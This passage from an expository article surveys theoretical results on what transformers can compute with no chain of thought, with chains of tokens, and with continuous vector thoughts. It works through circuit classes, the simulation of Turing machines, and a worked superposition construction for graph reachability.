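# Continuous and discrete chain of thought: what each lets a transformer compute

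## Reasoning in tokens and reasoning in vectors

In chain of thought, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers a question. Each step is a token, a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and the model reads its own tokens back in as input. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues trained language models to reason without writing out these steps. Their method, Coconut (from "chain of continuous thought"), takes the vector of numbers that the model computes just before it would pick a token and feeds it back as the next input. This is called continuous chain of thought. The older technique is called discrete chain of thought because each step ends in a choice from a finite list.

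A vector of a few thousand numbers can hold far more information than one word, so a model that reasons in vectors might be able to solve problems that a model that reasons in tokens cannot. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or hardware needed to solve them, can test this, but only with exact definitions of the models, the problems and what it means for a model to be able to solve a problem.

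### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the computation layer by layer. The model first turns the token $w_i$ at position $i$ into a vector of $d$ numbers, its embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the position:

$$x_i = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i).$$

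The vectors then go through a fixed number of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$ measures how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$. A softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and position $i$ receives the weighted average of the values. In models that generate text, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The second part, the feed-forward layer, applies the same small network to each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix $W_O$ converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

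Within a layer, all positions can compute at the same time, but each layer has to wait for the one below it. A single pass therefore does a lot of work in parallel and little in sequence. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) bound the amount of sequential work for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They broke the models down into simple operations on one or two numbers, such as additions and multiplications, and looked for the longest sequence in which each operation needs the result of the one before. For the smallest model, the length is at most $4370 + 8\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens in the text. This bound is 4,490 at the maximum text length, and doubling the text adds only eight operations. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is 11,662, or 2.6 times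 as high. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Redwood Research, 2026) uses a related measure and finds that, across open models, serial depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

Chain of thought gets around the limit by feeding a result from the network's last layer back to its first, so ten steps amount to ten passes through the network in sequence.

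### Four update rules and one small question

Suppose a prompt lists five one-way connections between points: A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→G. A model must say whether E or G can be reached from A. The answer is E, which is two connections away. This is a small case of graph reachability. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same format for its proofs and experiments: a list of edges, a starting point and two candidates, exactly one of which is reachable. Suppose also that the model can follow only one connection per pass, so it needs at least two passes.

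Write $h_1,\dots,h_t$ for the vectors in the input so far, $\mathrm{TF}(h_1,\dots,h_t)$ for the vector that the last layer produces at the last position, and $u_v$ for the embedding of token $v$. Discrete chain of thought computes the probabilities

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_O\,\mathrm{TF}(h_1,\dots,h_t)\big),$$

picks one token $v$, either at random according to $p$ or by taking the most probable, and sets $h_{t+1} = u_v$. Starting from A, the model gives B and C a probability of one half each and has to pick. If it picks C, the next token is E and two steps were enough. If it picks B, the next token is D, a dead end, and the model has to write C and E after that. Whatever else the last layer computed about the option it passed over is gone from that position's output, although the model can still read the prompt and recompute it.

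In continuous chain of thought the update is shorter:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{TF}(h_1,\dots,h_t).$$

With suitable weights, the first continuous thought can be a superposition, a sum of the embeddings of B and C from which a later pass can still read both. The model does not compute token probabilities or choose between B and C. The second thought can hold D and E in the same way. The model then compares the contents of that thought with the two candidates, so two steps are enough whichever branch is correct.

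Soft tokens stand between these two. The model computes $p$ as before but feeds back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

$$h_{t+1} = \sum_v p_v\,u_v.$$

On the small question, the first soft token is half of B's embedding plus half of C's. If the model treats this mixture as two separate options, the second soft token is half of D's embedding plus half of E's. Zhang and colleagues proposed this method in *Soft Thinking* (2025) as a way of running existing models without retraining them. In one of their examples, the model was about to multiply and assigned a higher probability to 4 than to 30, so the next input was a blend of the two numbers' embeddings with more of the 4. In practice, the average usually covers only the $k$ most probable tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one (*Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning*, 2026). Most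 authors call the blended vector a "soft token", but *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) calls it a "soft input" and uses "soft token" for the probabilities.

A soft token is a weighted average of token embeddings, so it always lies in their convex hull. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) offers this as the intuitive reason why ordinary models can process soft tokens at all. Coconut's continuous thoughts can lie anywhere in the space. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* that Coconut skips mapping the hidden vector to the vocabulary and back, and therefore skips the softmax.

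A looped transformer feeds back everything. Let $F$ be the map from the whole sequence of input vectors to the whole sequence of output vectors. Then loop $k+1$ computes

$$\big(h_1^{(k+1)},\dots,h_n^{(k+1)}\big) = F\big(h_1^{(k)},\dots,h_n^{(k)}\big).$$

Each loop changes every vector in the sequence without making the sequence longer. On the small question, the first loop can mark the positions of B and C in the prompt as reached from A, and the second loop can mark D and E. A continuous chain of thought instead adds one new vector per step and leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

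### What "can solve" means

The expressive power of a model is the set of problems for which some setting of its weights gives the right answer on every input, whether or not training would find those weights. A problem covers inputs of all lengths. Graph reachability is a problem, and the question about A, E and G is one input to it. A proof of expressive power is usually a construction, in which somebody writes down the weight matrices by hand and checks that they work.

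A model may be able to compute something in theory and still be hard to train to do it. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) prove the same theorems for Coconut and looped transformers, but they ran their experiments only on looped transformers, which they found easier to train. Butt and colleagues see a similar problem across the field. They write that the theoretical case for vectors is strong, but that training has to send gradients back through the whole chain, which limited Coconut to six continuous thoughts.

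Benchmark accuracy also differs from expressive power. In Xu and Sato's experiments, a looped transformer answered 80.8% of graph connectivity questions correctly after two loops and 99.0% after six. By the definition above, a model that errs on even one input has not solved the problem. Even a perfect score would not prove that a model had solved it, since a test set contains finitely many inputs of a few lengths. Failure in training is weak evidence that a transformer cannot solve a problem, because weights that work may exist even if gradient descent does not find them.

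### The terms of a comparison

*The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that compute in vectors, describes vectors as "a more continuous, compact, and expressive medium" than text. Its introduction doesn't specify the number of steps, width or precision for which this holds, and without these the claim that vectors are more expressive can't be proved or refuted.

A fair comparison of token chains and vector chains gives both the same number of steps, because token chains get strictly stronger as they get longer. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any reasonable function $r(n)$ that is at least the input length $n$, and any $\varepsilon > 0$, a transformer with on the order of $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ token steps can solve some problem that no transformer can solve with on the order of $r(n)$. For example,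 a token chain of $n^{1.01}$ steps can solve a problem that a token chain of $n$ steps cannot. If a comparison gives the vector chain more steps, the gap it finds may come from the extra steps alone.

Width is the number of coordinates in each vector, and precision is the number of bits in each coordinate. Theorists let both grow with the input. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that telling $n$ positions apart takes about $\log n$ bits per position, so width times precision must be at least that large. Proofs about reasoning in vectors often assume much more. Zhu and colleagues give every token, and hence every vertex of the graph, an embedding at right angles to all the others, so the width must grow with the number of vertices. Xu and Sato allow a width polynomial in $n$ and compare it to the number of processors in a parallel computer.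 Precision has sharper effects than width. With a fixed number of bits, a weight of $1/n$ rounds to zero once $n$ is large enough, and the model can no longer average over the whole input. Theorists usually compromise on log-precision, where the number of bits is proportional to $\log n$.

A token chain is random when the model samples its tokens. A Coconut chain is a fixed function of the prompt, so randomness can enter only at the answer. This lack of randomness is why Butt and colleagues add random noise to their soft tokens before they apply reinforcement learning. Comparing a sampled token chain with a deterministic vector chain therefore changes both whether the model reasons in tokens or vectors and whether its reasoning is random.

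The last choice, uniformity, is whether one set of weights must handle inputs of every length or each length may have its own model. Svete and colleagues show how much this can matter. In their example, all Turing machines (idealised computer programs) are numbered, and the task is to decide, given a string of $n$ ones, whether machine number $n$ ever halts. No algorithm can decide this for all $n$, but a family with one circuit per length can, because each circuit only needs the right yes or no built in. Theorists rule out such cases by requiring a single simple algorithm that constructs all the models. Xu and Sato, following a convention in the study of parallel computation, do not require this.

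Svete and colleagues also prove that some of these choices stop mattering once a transformer has enough blank filler tokens after its input. The type of attention, extra width and the stricter forms of uniformity then make no difference to what it can solve, but precision and depth still do.

### The classes of problems

Complexity theorists describe parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth corresponds to time when there are enough processors for all the gates, so circuits are a natural match for transformers. Every circuit in the table below has size polynomial in $n$. Each class contains the ones above it, provided that a simple algorithm constructs the circuits, which is required for every class except P/poly.

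| Class | What solves its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Circuits of constant depth with AND, OR and NOT gates | Does a string of bits contain two 1s in a row? |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus majority gates | Are more than half of the bits 1? |
| NC¹ | Circuits of depth $\log n$ whose gates take two inputs at most | Is a given formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs true for given values? |
| L | An algorithm with working memory proportional to $\log n$ | Does a path join two points when all connections run both ways? |
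| TC¹ | Circuits of depth $\log n$ with majority gates | Does a path join two points when connections run one way? |
| P | An algorithm that runs in polynomial time | Can a planner reach a given expected reward when actions have random results with known odds? |
| P/poly | Circuits of polynomial size, with a separate one allowed for each length | Does Turing machine number $n$ halt? |

The pattern continues with TC² and beyond: TC$^k$ has circuits of depth $\log^k n$.

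Only the first and last separations in this chain of classes are proven. AC⁰ is strictly smaller than TC⁰ because no AC⁰ circuit family computes majority, and P is strictly smaller than P/poly because of the halting example. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has ruled out TC⁰ = P, which would make all the classes in between equal too. Few complexity theorists believe this, and the planning problem is a standard example of one that can be solved in polynomial time but probably not by shallow circuits. Still, a theorem that uses these classes to separate vectors from tokens depends on the unproven assumption that the classes differ. Xu and Sato's separations in favour of vectors, for example, show that if TC$^{k-1}$ is strictly smaller than TC$^k$, then $\log^k n$ steps in vectors solve more problems than $\log^k n$ steps in tokens.

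### More power, or fewer steps

The claim that reasoning in vectors is more powerful than reasoning in tokens can have a strong or a weak meaning. The strong version is that a transformer can solve some problem in polynomially many steps with vectors but not with tokens. The weak version is that both can solve the same problems, but vectors need fewer steps.

The strong version is hard to establish. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with log-precision, an idealised form of attention and polynomially many token steps solve exactly the problems in P. To solve more than these transformers can, a vector chain has to solve a problem outside P, or the comparison has to be made under different assumptions, for instance by allowing a separate model for each input length.

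Zhu and colleagues' theorem on graph reachability concerns efficiency, since both continuous thoughts and discrete tokens can solve the problem. They show that a two-layer transformer needs only $D$ continuous thoughts, where $D$ is the greatest distance between two connected vertices. The best construction they know of for tokens takes on the order of $n^2$ steps on a graph with $n$ vertices, though they say it remains unclear whether fewer would be enough.

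Taking fewer steps does not necessarily mean doing less computation. A token step takes little computation because the model keeps its earlier results in memory, whereas a looped transformer recomputes the whole sequence on every loop. Xu and Sato defend counting the two equally because modern hardware spends much of a token step waiting for memory, so a loop and a token step take a comparable time. The looped transformer still does more arithmetic per step.

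## What a transformer can compute with no chain of thought and with a chain of tokens

A transformer that answers without a chain of thought has the same number of layers however long the question is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a log-precision transformer of this kind can only solve problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates.

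### From layers to circuits

The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit and adds up the depths. It relies on the vectors being small: Merrill and Sabharwal limit the whole vector at each position to $c\log_2 n$ bits, for some constant $c$, so it has at most $n^c$ possible values. A circuit can compute any function of such a vector as a look-up table. It has one AND gate for each possible input, which outputs 1 only for that input, and one OR gate for each output bit, which combines the AND gates for the inputs where that bit should be 1. With NOT gates at the bottom, the circuit has depth 3 and size roughly $n^c$, however complicated the function is.

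The circuit for the whole transformer then goes as follows:

1. **Embedding.** A table turns each token and its position into a vector. This takes depth 3.
2. **Attention scores.** The score for positions $i$ and $j$ depends on two vectors, so a table for $2c\log_2 n$ bits can compute it. There are about $n^2$ pairs, but their tables sit side by side and add size, not depth. This takes depth 3.
3. **Normalisation.** To turn scores into weights, the circuit must add up $n$ of them. Together they have too many bits for a table, but majority gates can add $n$ short numbers in some constant depth $d_\oplus$.
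4. **Weighted average.** Tables multiply each vector by its weight (depth 3), and another addition sums the results (depth $d_\oplus$).
5. **Feed-forward layer.** One more table at each position (depth 3).

Steps 2 to 5 make up one layer, so a transformer with $m$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,m.$$

The input length $n$ does not appear in this formula. The proof does not depend on how the model calculates its attention scores, so neither a better form of attention nor better training would remove the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that the limit applies to any architecture as easy to run in parallel as a transformer, which is the trade-off in their title. They also show that one algorithm with very little memory can write out the circuits for all input lengths, so the bound holds for uniform TC⁰. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, their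 2022 companion paper, reaches a similar limit through logic, using statements such as "more than half of the positions hold a 1".

The theorem does not rule out a large model solving short instances of a hard problem, and it does not apply to models whose depth grows with input length.

The additions in steps 3 and 4 need the most care. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, object that earlier proofs compute the exact total and round it once, whereas real hardware rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 has no numbers between 256 and 258, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Li and colleagues prove that the TC⁰ bound still holds with this kind of rounding for fixed-point numbers, and they leave the floating-point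 case open. More precision doesn't seem to let a transformer exceed the bound, since *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends it to precision far beyond anything practical.

With a fixed number of bits, the limit drops to AC⁰, which has no majority gates. Li and colleagues prove this by treating the running total as a machine with finitely many states. Rounded addition never reverses the order of two totals. Adding the same sequence of numbers repeatedly can therefore only move the total in one direction until it stops changing, so it never cycles. Telling odd from even requires a cycle of length two, which is why these transformers cannot decide whether a long enough string has an even number of 1s.

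### Shuffling five objects

The problem is to decide whether five objects in a row end up where they started after a list of $n$ rearrangements. Each rearrangement is a permutation, written as five numbers that give the old place of each object in the new row. For example, 2 1 3 4 5 swaps the first two objects.

Suppose that the list has four instructions: swap the first two objects, move the first object to the end, swap the first two again, and move the last object to the front. Starting from 1 2 3 4 5, the row becomes

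$$2\,1\,3\,4\,5 \;\to\; 1\,3\,4\,5\,2 \;\to\; 3\,1\,4\,5\,2 \;\to\; 2\,3\,1\,4\,5,$$

and the answer is no. If both swaps come first, they cancel out, the other two moves cancel out as well, and the answer is yes. A model therefore can't just count how often each instruction occurs. It can do this for addition modulo 7, where attention averages the numbers and the feed-forward layer works out the remainder.

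A circuit can still process the list partly in parallel by combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, finishing after about $\log_2 n$ rounds. The problem is therefore in NC¹, but a transformer of fixed depth has too few layers to do this once the list is long enough. Barrington proved in 1986 that the problem is as hard as any in NC¹, because a simple constant-depth circuit can translate every other NC¹ problem into a list of permutations of five objects. If a log-precision transformer could solve it with no chain of thought, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class, which most complexity theorists do not believe.

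A chain of thought makes the problem easy. There are only 120 permutations of five objects, so the vocabulary can have a token for each. At step $k$, the model reads its previous token, which holds the arrangement so far, looks up instruction $k$ in the prompt, and writes the new arrangement. The same table of $120 \times 120 = 14{,}400$ entries gives the new arrangement at every step, however long the list is. After $n$ tokens, the model compares the last arrangement with the first.

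Li and colleagues tested this with small transformers trained from scratch. One group of models had to give the final arrangement straight away, and a second learned to write the running arrangements as a chain. A third was trained to predict the same running arrangements at the input positions, but could not feed its predictions back in. This control matters because a chain also gives a model more to learn from. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5, and only the models with a chain solved the task well. On addition modulo 7, shallow models did well without feeding anything back, at least for moderate lengths. The test of the chains was somewhat artificial, since it measured whether the model predicted every token correctly when given the correct tokens before it. Li and colleagues did this to save computation, and argue that it understates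 how often the model would get the final answer right.

### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial chains

How much a chain adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, relate the two in general. Write $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ for the problems that log-precision transformers can solve with on the order of $t$ token steps, where $t$ may depend on $n$. $\mathsf{TIME}(t)$ and $\mathsf{SPACE}(t)$ are the problems that a Turing machine can solve with that many steps or that many cells of memory, and a tilde means that logarithmic factors do not count. Then

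$$\mathsf{TIME}(t) \;\subseteq\; \mathsf{CoT}(t) \;\subseteq\; \mathsf{SPACE}(t + \log n) \,\cap\, \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2).$$

A chain with a logarithmic number of steps adds almost nothing. The formula places these models in L, which leaves open whether they can compute more than models without a chain. Li and colleagues give a tighter bound, TC⁰, or AC⁰ if the model's precision is a fixed number of bits. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the number of possible chains of length $c\log_2 n$ is $n^{c\log_2 V}$, which is polynomial in $n$. A constant-depth circuit can therefore check all of them in parallel, testing whether the transformer would have produced each token, and output the answer from the one chain that passes.

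This argument depends on each token carrying a constant number of bits. If each step could pass on $\log_2 n$ bits, there would be $n^{\log_2 n}$ possible chains of $\log_2 n$ steps, too many for a polynomial-size circuit to try. The proof that short chains do not help therefore does not apply to continuous thoughts.

With a linear number of steps, a transformer can recognise every regular language. These are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once from left to right, and they include the shuffling problem, which needs 120 states. Every language that a transformer can recognise with a linear chain is context-sensitive, meaning that it can be recognised with a linear amount of (nondeterministic) memory. Linear chains cannot recognise all context-free languages, the class that covers nested brackets and the grammars of most programming languages,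 unless these languages can be parsed in roughly quadratic time. The fastest known parsing algorithm takes as long as multiplying two matrices.

A transformer can solve graph reachability in on the order of $n^2$ chain-of-thought steps by simulating depth-first search. Later work has looked for the minimum number of tokens needed for this and other problems. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

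### How a chain of tokens runs a program

The first half of the equality with P is that a chain of tokens can imitate a Turing machine, which has a finite set of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. The model works out the symbol under the head from the earlier tokens instead of storing the tape. Kolaitis and Sengupta break this down into three operations: the model adds up the moves so far to find where the head is, finds the most recent step at which the head was in the same place, and reads off the symbol the machine wrote at that step.

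Suppose the machine writes X in cell 1 and moves right, then writes Y in cell 2 and moves left. The moves cancel, so the head is back at cell 1. It last wrote X there, so the model reads X.

The hard part is that attention computes averages and not sums. At position $i$, the model does not get the head position $x$, only $x/i$, and at another position the denominator is different, so it can't compare the two directly. Merrill and Sabharwal get around this with layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers that rescales vectors to a fixed length. From $x/i$ and $1/i$ the model builds a vector with four coordinates, and the rescaling cancels the unknown $i$:

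$$\phi(x) = \frac{(x,\,1,\,-x,\,-1)}{\sqrt{2x^2+2}}, \qquad \phi(q)\cdot\phi(k) = \frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}}.$$

The dot product equals 1 when $q = k$ and is smaller otherwise, so attention can pick out the steps at which the head was in the right cell. Another term in the score favours the most recent of these steps. If the machine has never visited the cell, no earlier step matches, and the model reads the symbol from the prompt if the cell is part of the input and treats the cell as blank otherwise.

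This construction uses idealised attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions. It also needs a slightly unusual layer normalisation that can act on part of a vector, and it requires that no position attend to itself. The upper bounds do not depend on these assumptions.

The other half of the equality is that a Turing machine can simulate the transformer without much slowdown. For $t$ token steps, it computes $n + t$ passes, including those that read the prompt. In each pass, it compares one query with at most $n + t$ stored keys and does arithmetic on numbers of $O(\log n)$ bits. The total is $(n+t)^2$ operations up to logarithmic factors, which is polynomial in $n$ whenever $t$ is. To bound memory, the machine can instead store only the tokens, recompute everything else for each new token, and then erase its working memory.

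### One gate per token

Li and colleagues use circuits in place of Turing machines. They prove that a transformer with a constant number of bits per coordinate and a width of $O(\log n)$ can evaluate any circuit with $T$ gates in $T$ token steps.

The model writes the output of one gate at each step, in an order in which every gate comes after its inputs. The position embedding tells it what to do: at each position, it holds the type of the next gate and the addresses of that gate's two inputs. The first attention layer fetches one input bit, $a$, and the second fetches the other, $b$. The feed-forward layer then computes

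$$\max(0,\,1-a-c) + \max(0,\,a+b+c-2),$$

where $c$ is 0 for a NOT gate and 1 for an AND gate. For $c=0$ this equals $1-a$, which is NOT $a$. For $c=1$ it is 1 only if $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Since any circuit can be built from these two gates, two layers are enough.

For example, a circuit can check whether the first of two bits is 0 and the second is 1 by applying a NOT gate to the first bit, then an AND gate to the result and the second bit. On the input 0 1, the model writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate, and this second 1 is the answer.

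Here the position embeddings encode the circuit, and since each input length can have a different circuit, each length needs its own model. With polynomially many steps, these models solve exactly the problems in P/poly. That class includes the version of the halting problem from the previous section, since a designer could in principle build the answers into the embeddings. If one set of weights must work for all lengths, transformers with polynomially many steps solve exactly the problems in P.

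Li and colleagues also show that if the width can be any polynomial in $n$ and the precision is logarithmic, transformers with $T$ token steps compute exactly the functions that circuits with $T+1$ gates can, where each gate may compute any function in TC⁰. Extra width makes a model strictly more powerful when it is limited to, say, $n^2$ steps, but this advantage disappears once any polynomial number of steps is allowed.

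### What is proved and what is conjectured

All the containments above are proved, including the TC⁰ bound and the equalities with P and P/poly. Any claim that a transformer cannot solve a particular problem without a chain depends on conjectures. The table below includes NL, the class of problems that a simple algorithm can translate into directed graph reachability.

| Problem | Token steps that are enough | A model without a chain could solve it only if |
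|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s even? (fixed number of bits) | Linear | Impossible, proved |
| Do $n$ permutations of five objects cancel out? | Linear | TC⁰ = NC¹ |
| Does a directed path join two points? | Quadratic | TC⁰ = NL |
| What does a given circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates output on a given input? | Polynomial | TC⁰ = P |

The result in the first row is unconditional because AC⁰ circuits provably cannot compute parity, so fixed-precision models can compute more with a chain. It does not apply to log-precision models, which can compute parity without a chain.

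Log-precision models of fixed width also provably gain from a chain of thought. With $t = 0$, Merrill and Sabharwal's time bound implies that such a model can solve only problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $n^2$ steps. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that Turing machines can solve more problems in $n^3$ steps, and a chain of $n^3$ tokens can imitate those machines. So these transformers can solve some problems with a long chain that they cannot solve without one. However, the theorem produces only artificial examples, and nobody has proved that shuffling or graph reachability is one of these problems. The argument also fails for models of polynomial width, because Li and colleagues show that these can solve everything in TC⁰ without a chain, and TC⁰ might equal P.

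### Softmax, fewer bits and summaries

The weakest point of these constructions is their idealised attention. Real models use softmax, which gives every position some weight, so the right position must score clearly higher than the others. In Merrill and Sabharwal's comparison, when the head is at cell 100, the correct cell scores 1 and, by the formula above, cell 101 scores only about five billionths less. A 32-bit number near 1 cannot represent such a small difference.

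Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) avoid the problem in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* by writing positions in binary. Every coordinate in their model's running vectors is −1, 0 or 1, and the correct position scores higher than the others by a clear margin, so softmax finds it even with heavy rounding. They estimate that bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. Simulating $t$ machine steps still takes on the order of $t$ tokens. However, the model is no longer fixed, because its depth and width must both grow with the logarithm of the longest computation it should handle.

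In a chain with summaries, the model stops now and then, writes a summary, and continues from the summary alone. For a Turing machine, the summary only has to contain the current tape and state. The total number of tokens stays on the order of $t$, but the context and the size of the model depend on how much memory the computation uses, not on how long it runs. A search that takes millions of steps on a small tape can therefore use a much smaller context and model than it would need without summaries.

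Brösamle and Eckstein tested whether their theory predicts how trained models behave by teaching small transformers to solve Sudokus with depth-first search. Models that used summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size with ordinary chains failed once the context got too long. Raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference to these failures, although earlier theory suggests it should help. A larger model did better. These results are decent evidence for their assumptions, but they come from one task. They also caution that transformers are hard to train even on regular languages, which are easy to express according to their theory.

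Brösamle and Eckstein know of only one construction that lets a single fixed transformer with softmax attention handle inputs of any length. It is by Jiang and colleagues (2026), and its chain is exponentially longer than the computation it simulates. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that no fixed transformer can do this with a fixed number of bits per number. For example, the sums 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on all have different answers. As the input gets longer, the rounded position encodings start to repeat and small attention weights round to zero, so the model eventually can't distinguish all the sums.

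Qiao and colleagues also show that in a softmax model with $m$ layers and unlimited precision, changing any one token except the last in an input of length $n$ moves the output by at most a constant times $(\ln n)^{m-1}/n$. This bound shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so when the answer depends on a single symbol, the model cannot keep a fixed margin between the right token and the runner-up on long inputs. The bound does not apply to idealised attention, because it can put all of its weight on one position.

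Qiao and colleagues count Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem among the results that hold only up to a maximum length. This is true in the sense that the construction's arithmetic needs more bits as the chain gets longer, although its weights stay the same. The equality with P therefore describes a model whose precision can grow without limit, and no physical model has unlimited precision.

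## How one vector can carry a whole search frontier

The token chain for graph reachability uses depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end, then goes back and tries the next. The two-layer transformer that Zhu and colleagues construct uses breadth-first search, in which each continuous thought extends every branch by one connection, so it needs only as many thoughts as the graph's diameter $D$, the greatest distance between two connected vertices. Their formal statement requires more than $D$ thoughts, but the proof requires only as many as the distance from the start to the reachable candidate.

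Write $\mathcal{V}_c$ for the set of vertices within $c$ connections of the starting vertex $r$, including $r$ itself, and $u_v$ for the embedding of vertex $v$. The $c$-th continuous thought is then

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{V}_c|}}\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}_c} u_v .$$

The embeddings have length one and are orthogonal, so dividing by $\sqrt{|\mathcal{V}_c|}$ gives the thought length one too. Orthogonality also makes it easy to check whether a vertex $v$ is in $\mathcal{V}_c$, because the dot product of $t_c$ with $u_v$ is $1/\sqrt{|\mathcal{V}_c|}$ if it is and zero otherwise. The thought holds the current frontier and every vertex the search found earlier.

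### Two layers for one round of search

The prompt lists each edge as a source, a target and an end-of-edge marker. It then gives a question marker, the two candidates, a marker that starts the reasoning, and the starting vertex. The continuous thoughts come next, followed by an answer marker that makes the model give its prediction. Each vector has four blocks of coordinates: a content block that holds the token's embedding, two empty buffers, and a position block.

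The first layer gathers the information about each edge in one place. It has five attention heads, which run in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices. Each head attends a fixed number of positions back from one kind of marker. Everywhere else it attends to the first token of the prompt, from which it copies nothing. At every edge marker, one head copies the source into the first buffer and another copies the target into the second. Two more heads copy the candidates into the second buffer of the reasoning marker. The last head copies the final thought into the first buffer of the answer marker.

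A head can look back $\ell$ positions because standard position encodings consist of sines and cosines, so a fixed rotation turns the encoding of position $j$ into that of position $j+\ell$. If the keys carry the rotated encodings, the query at position $i$ best matches the key at position $i-\ell$. Zhu and colleagues show that rotary position embeddings, another common type, also work. Their construction therefore doesn't need position embeddings made for one problem, unlike the construction by Li and colleagues that evaluates a circuit one gate per token.

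The second layer does the search, with a single head. The query of a thought is its content, and the key of an edge marker is the edge's source, multiplied by a large constant $\tau$. The score between thought $t_c$ and an edge from $s$ to $t$ is

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{3\,|\mathcal{V}_c|}} \ \text{ if } s\in\mathcal{V}_c, \qquad 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The 3 appears because an edge marker now holds three embeddings (its own, the source's and the target's), which the model has scaled down to a total length of one. When $\tau$ is large, softmax divides almost all the attention evenly among the edges that start inside $\mathcal{V}_c$. The head then adds the average of their targets to the thought.

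The feed-forward layer cleans up the resulting vector. It takes the vector's dot product with every embedding in the vocabulary, replaces each value with 1 if it reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, and adds up the embeddings that got a 1. Rescaling this sum to length one gives exactly $t_{c+1}$.

### The search on seven vertices

The example graph has edges r→a, r→b, a→c, b→d and e→f. The start is r, and the candidates are d and f. The table shows how the vector's coordinate along each vertex's embedding changes, leaving out the small amounts of noise.

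| Stage | r | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First pass, after attention | 1 | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First thought | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second pass, after attention | 0.577 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0 | 0 |
| Second thought | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 |

In the second pass, four edges start at a vertex in the first thought, so each gets a quarter of the attention. Each edge marker holds its target with a coordinate of 0.577, so a, b, c and d each receive a quarter of that, or 0.144. The edge from e to f gets almost nothing because e is not in the thought. With $\tau = 30$, for example, the four edges take 99.98% of the attention. The other 18 positions share the rest and leave a small trace of f, which the threshold removes.

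The threshold also makes the weights equal, and the search would fail without this. After attention, c and d have only a fifth of the weight of a and b. If the model only rescaled this vector, an edge out of c would score lower than an edge out of a. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between attention weights, so at $\tau = 30$ the edge out of a would get more than 4,000 times as much attention as the edge out of c, and the search would keep returning to vertices it had already found.

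For the prediction, the answer marker's first buffer holds the second thought. The second layer fetches the two candidates from the reasoning marker, and the feed-forward layer adds them to the thought. The thought already contained d, so the sum contains d twice and f only once. After rescaling, d has a coordinate of 0.632 and every other vertex in the sum has 0.316, so the model answers d.

A third thought would be identical to the second, since no edge leads out of c or d. Extra thoughts therefore do no harm, and a model that doesn't know the diameter can take $n$ of them. If each thought held only the newest vertices, the third would be empty and the answer would be lost.

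If a token chain starts with node a, it reaches a dead end at c and then has to write b and d as well. It therefore takes four steps, while the continuous chain takes two.

### What the proof assumes

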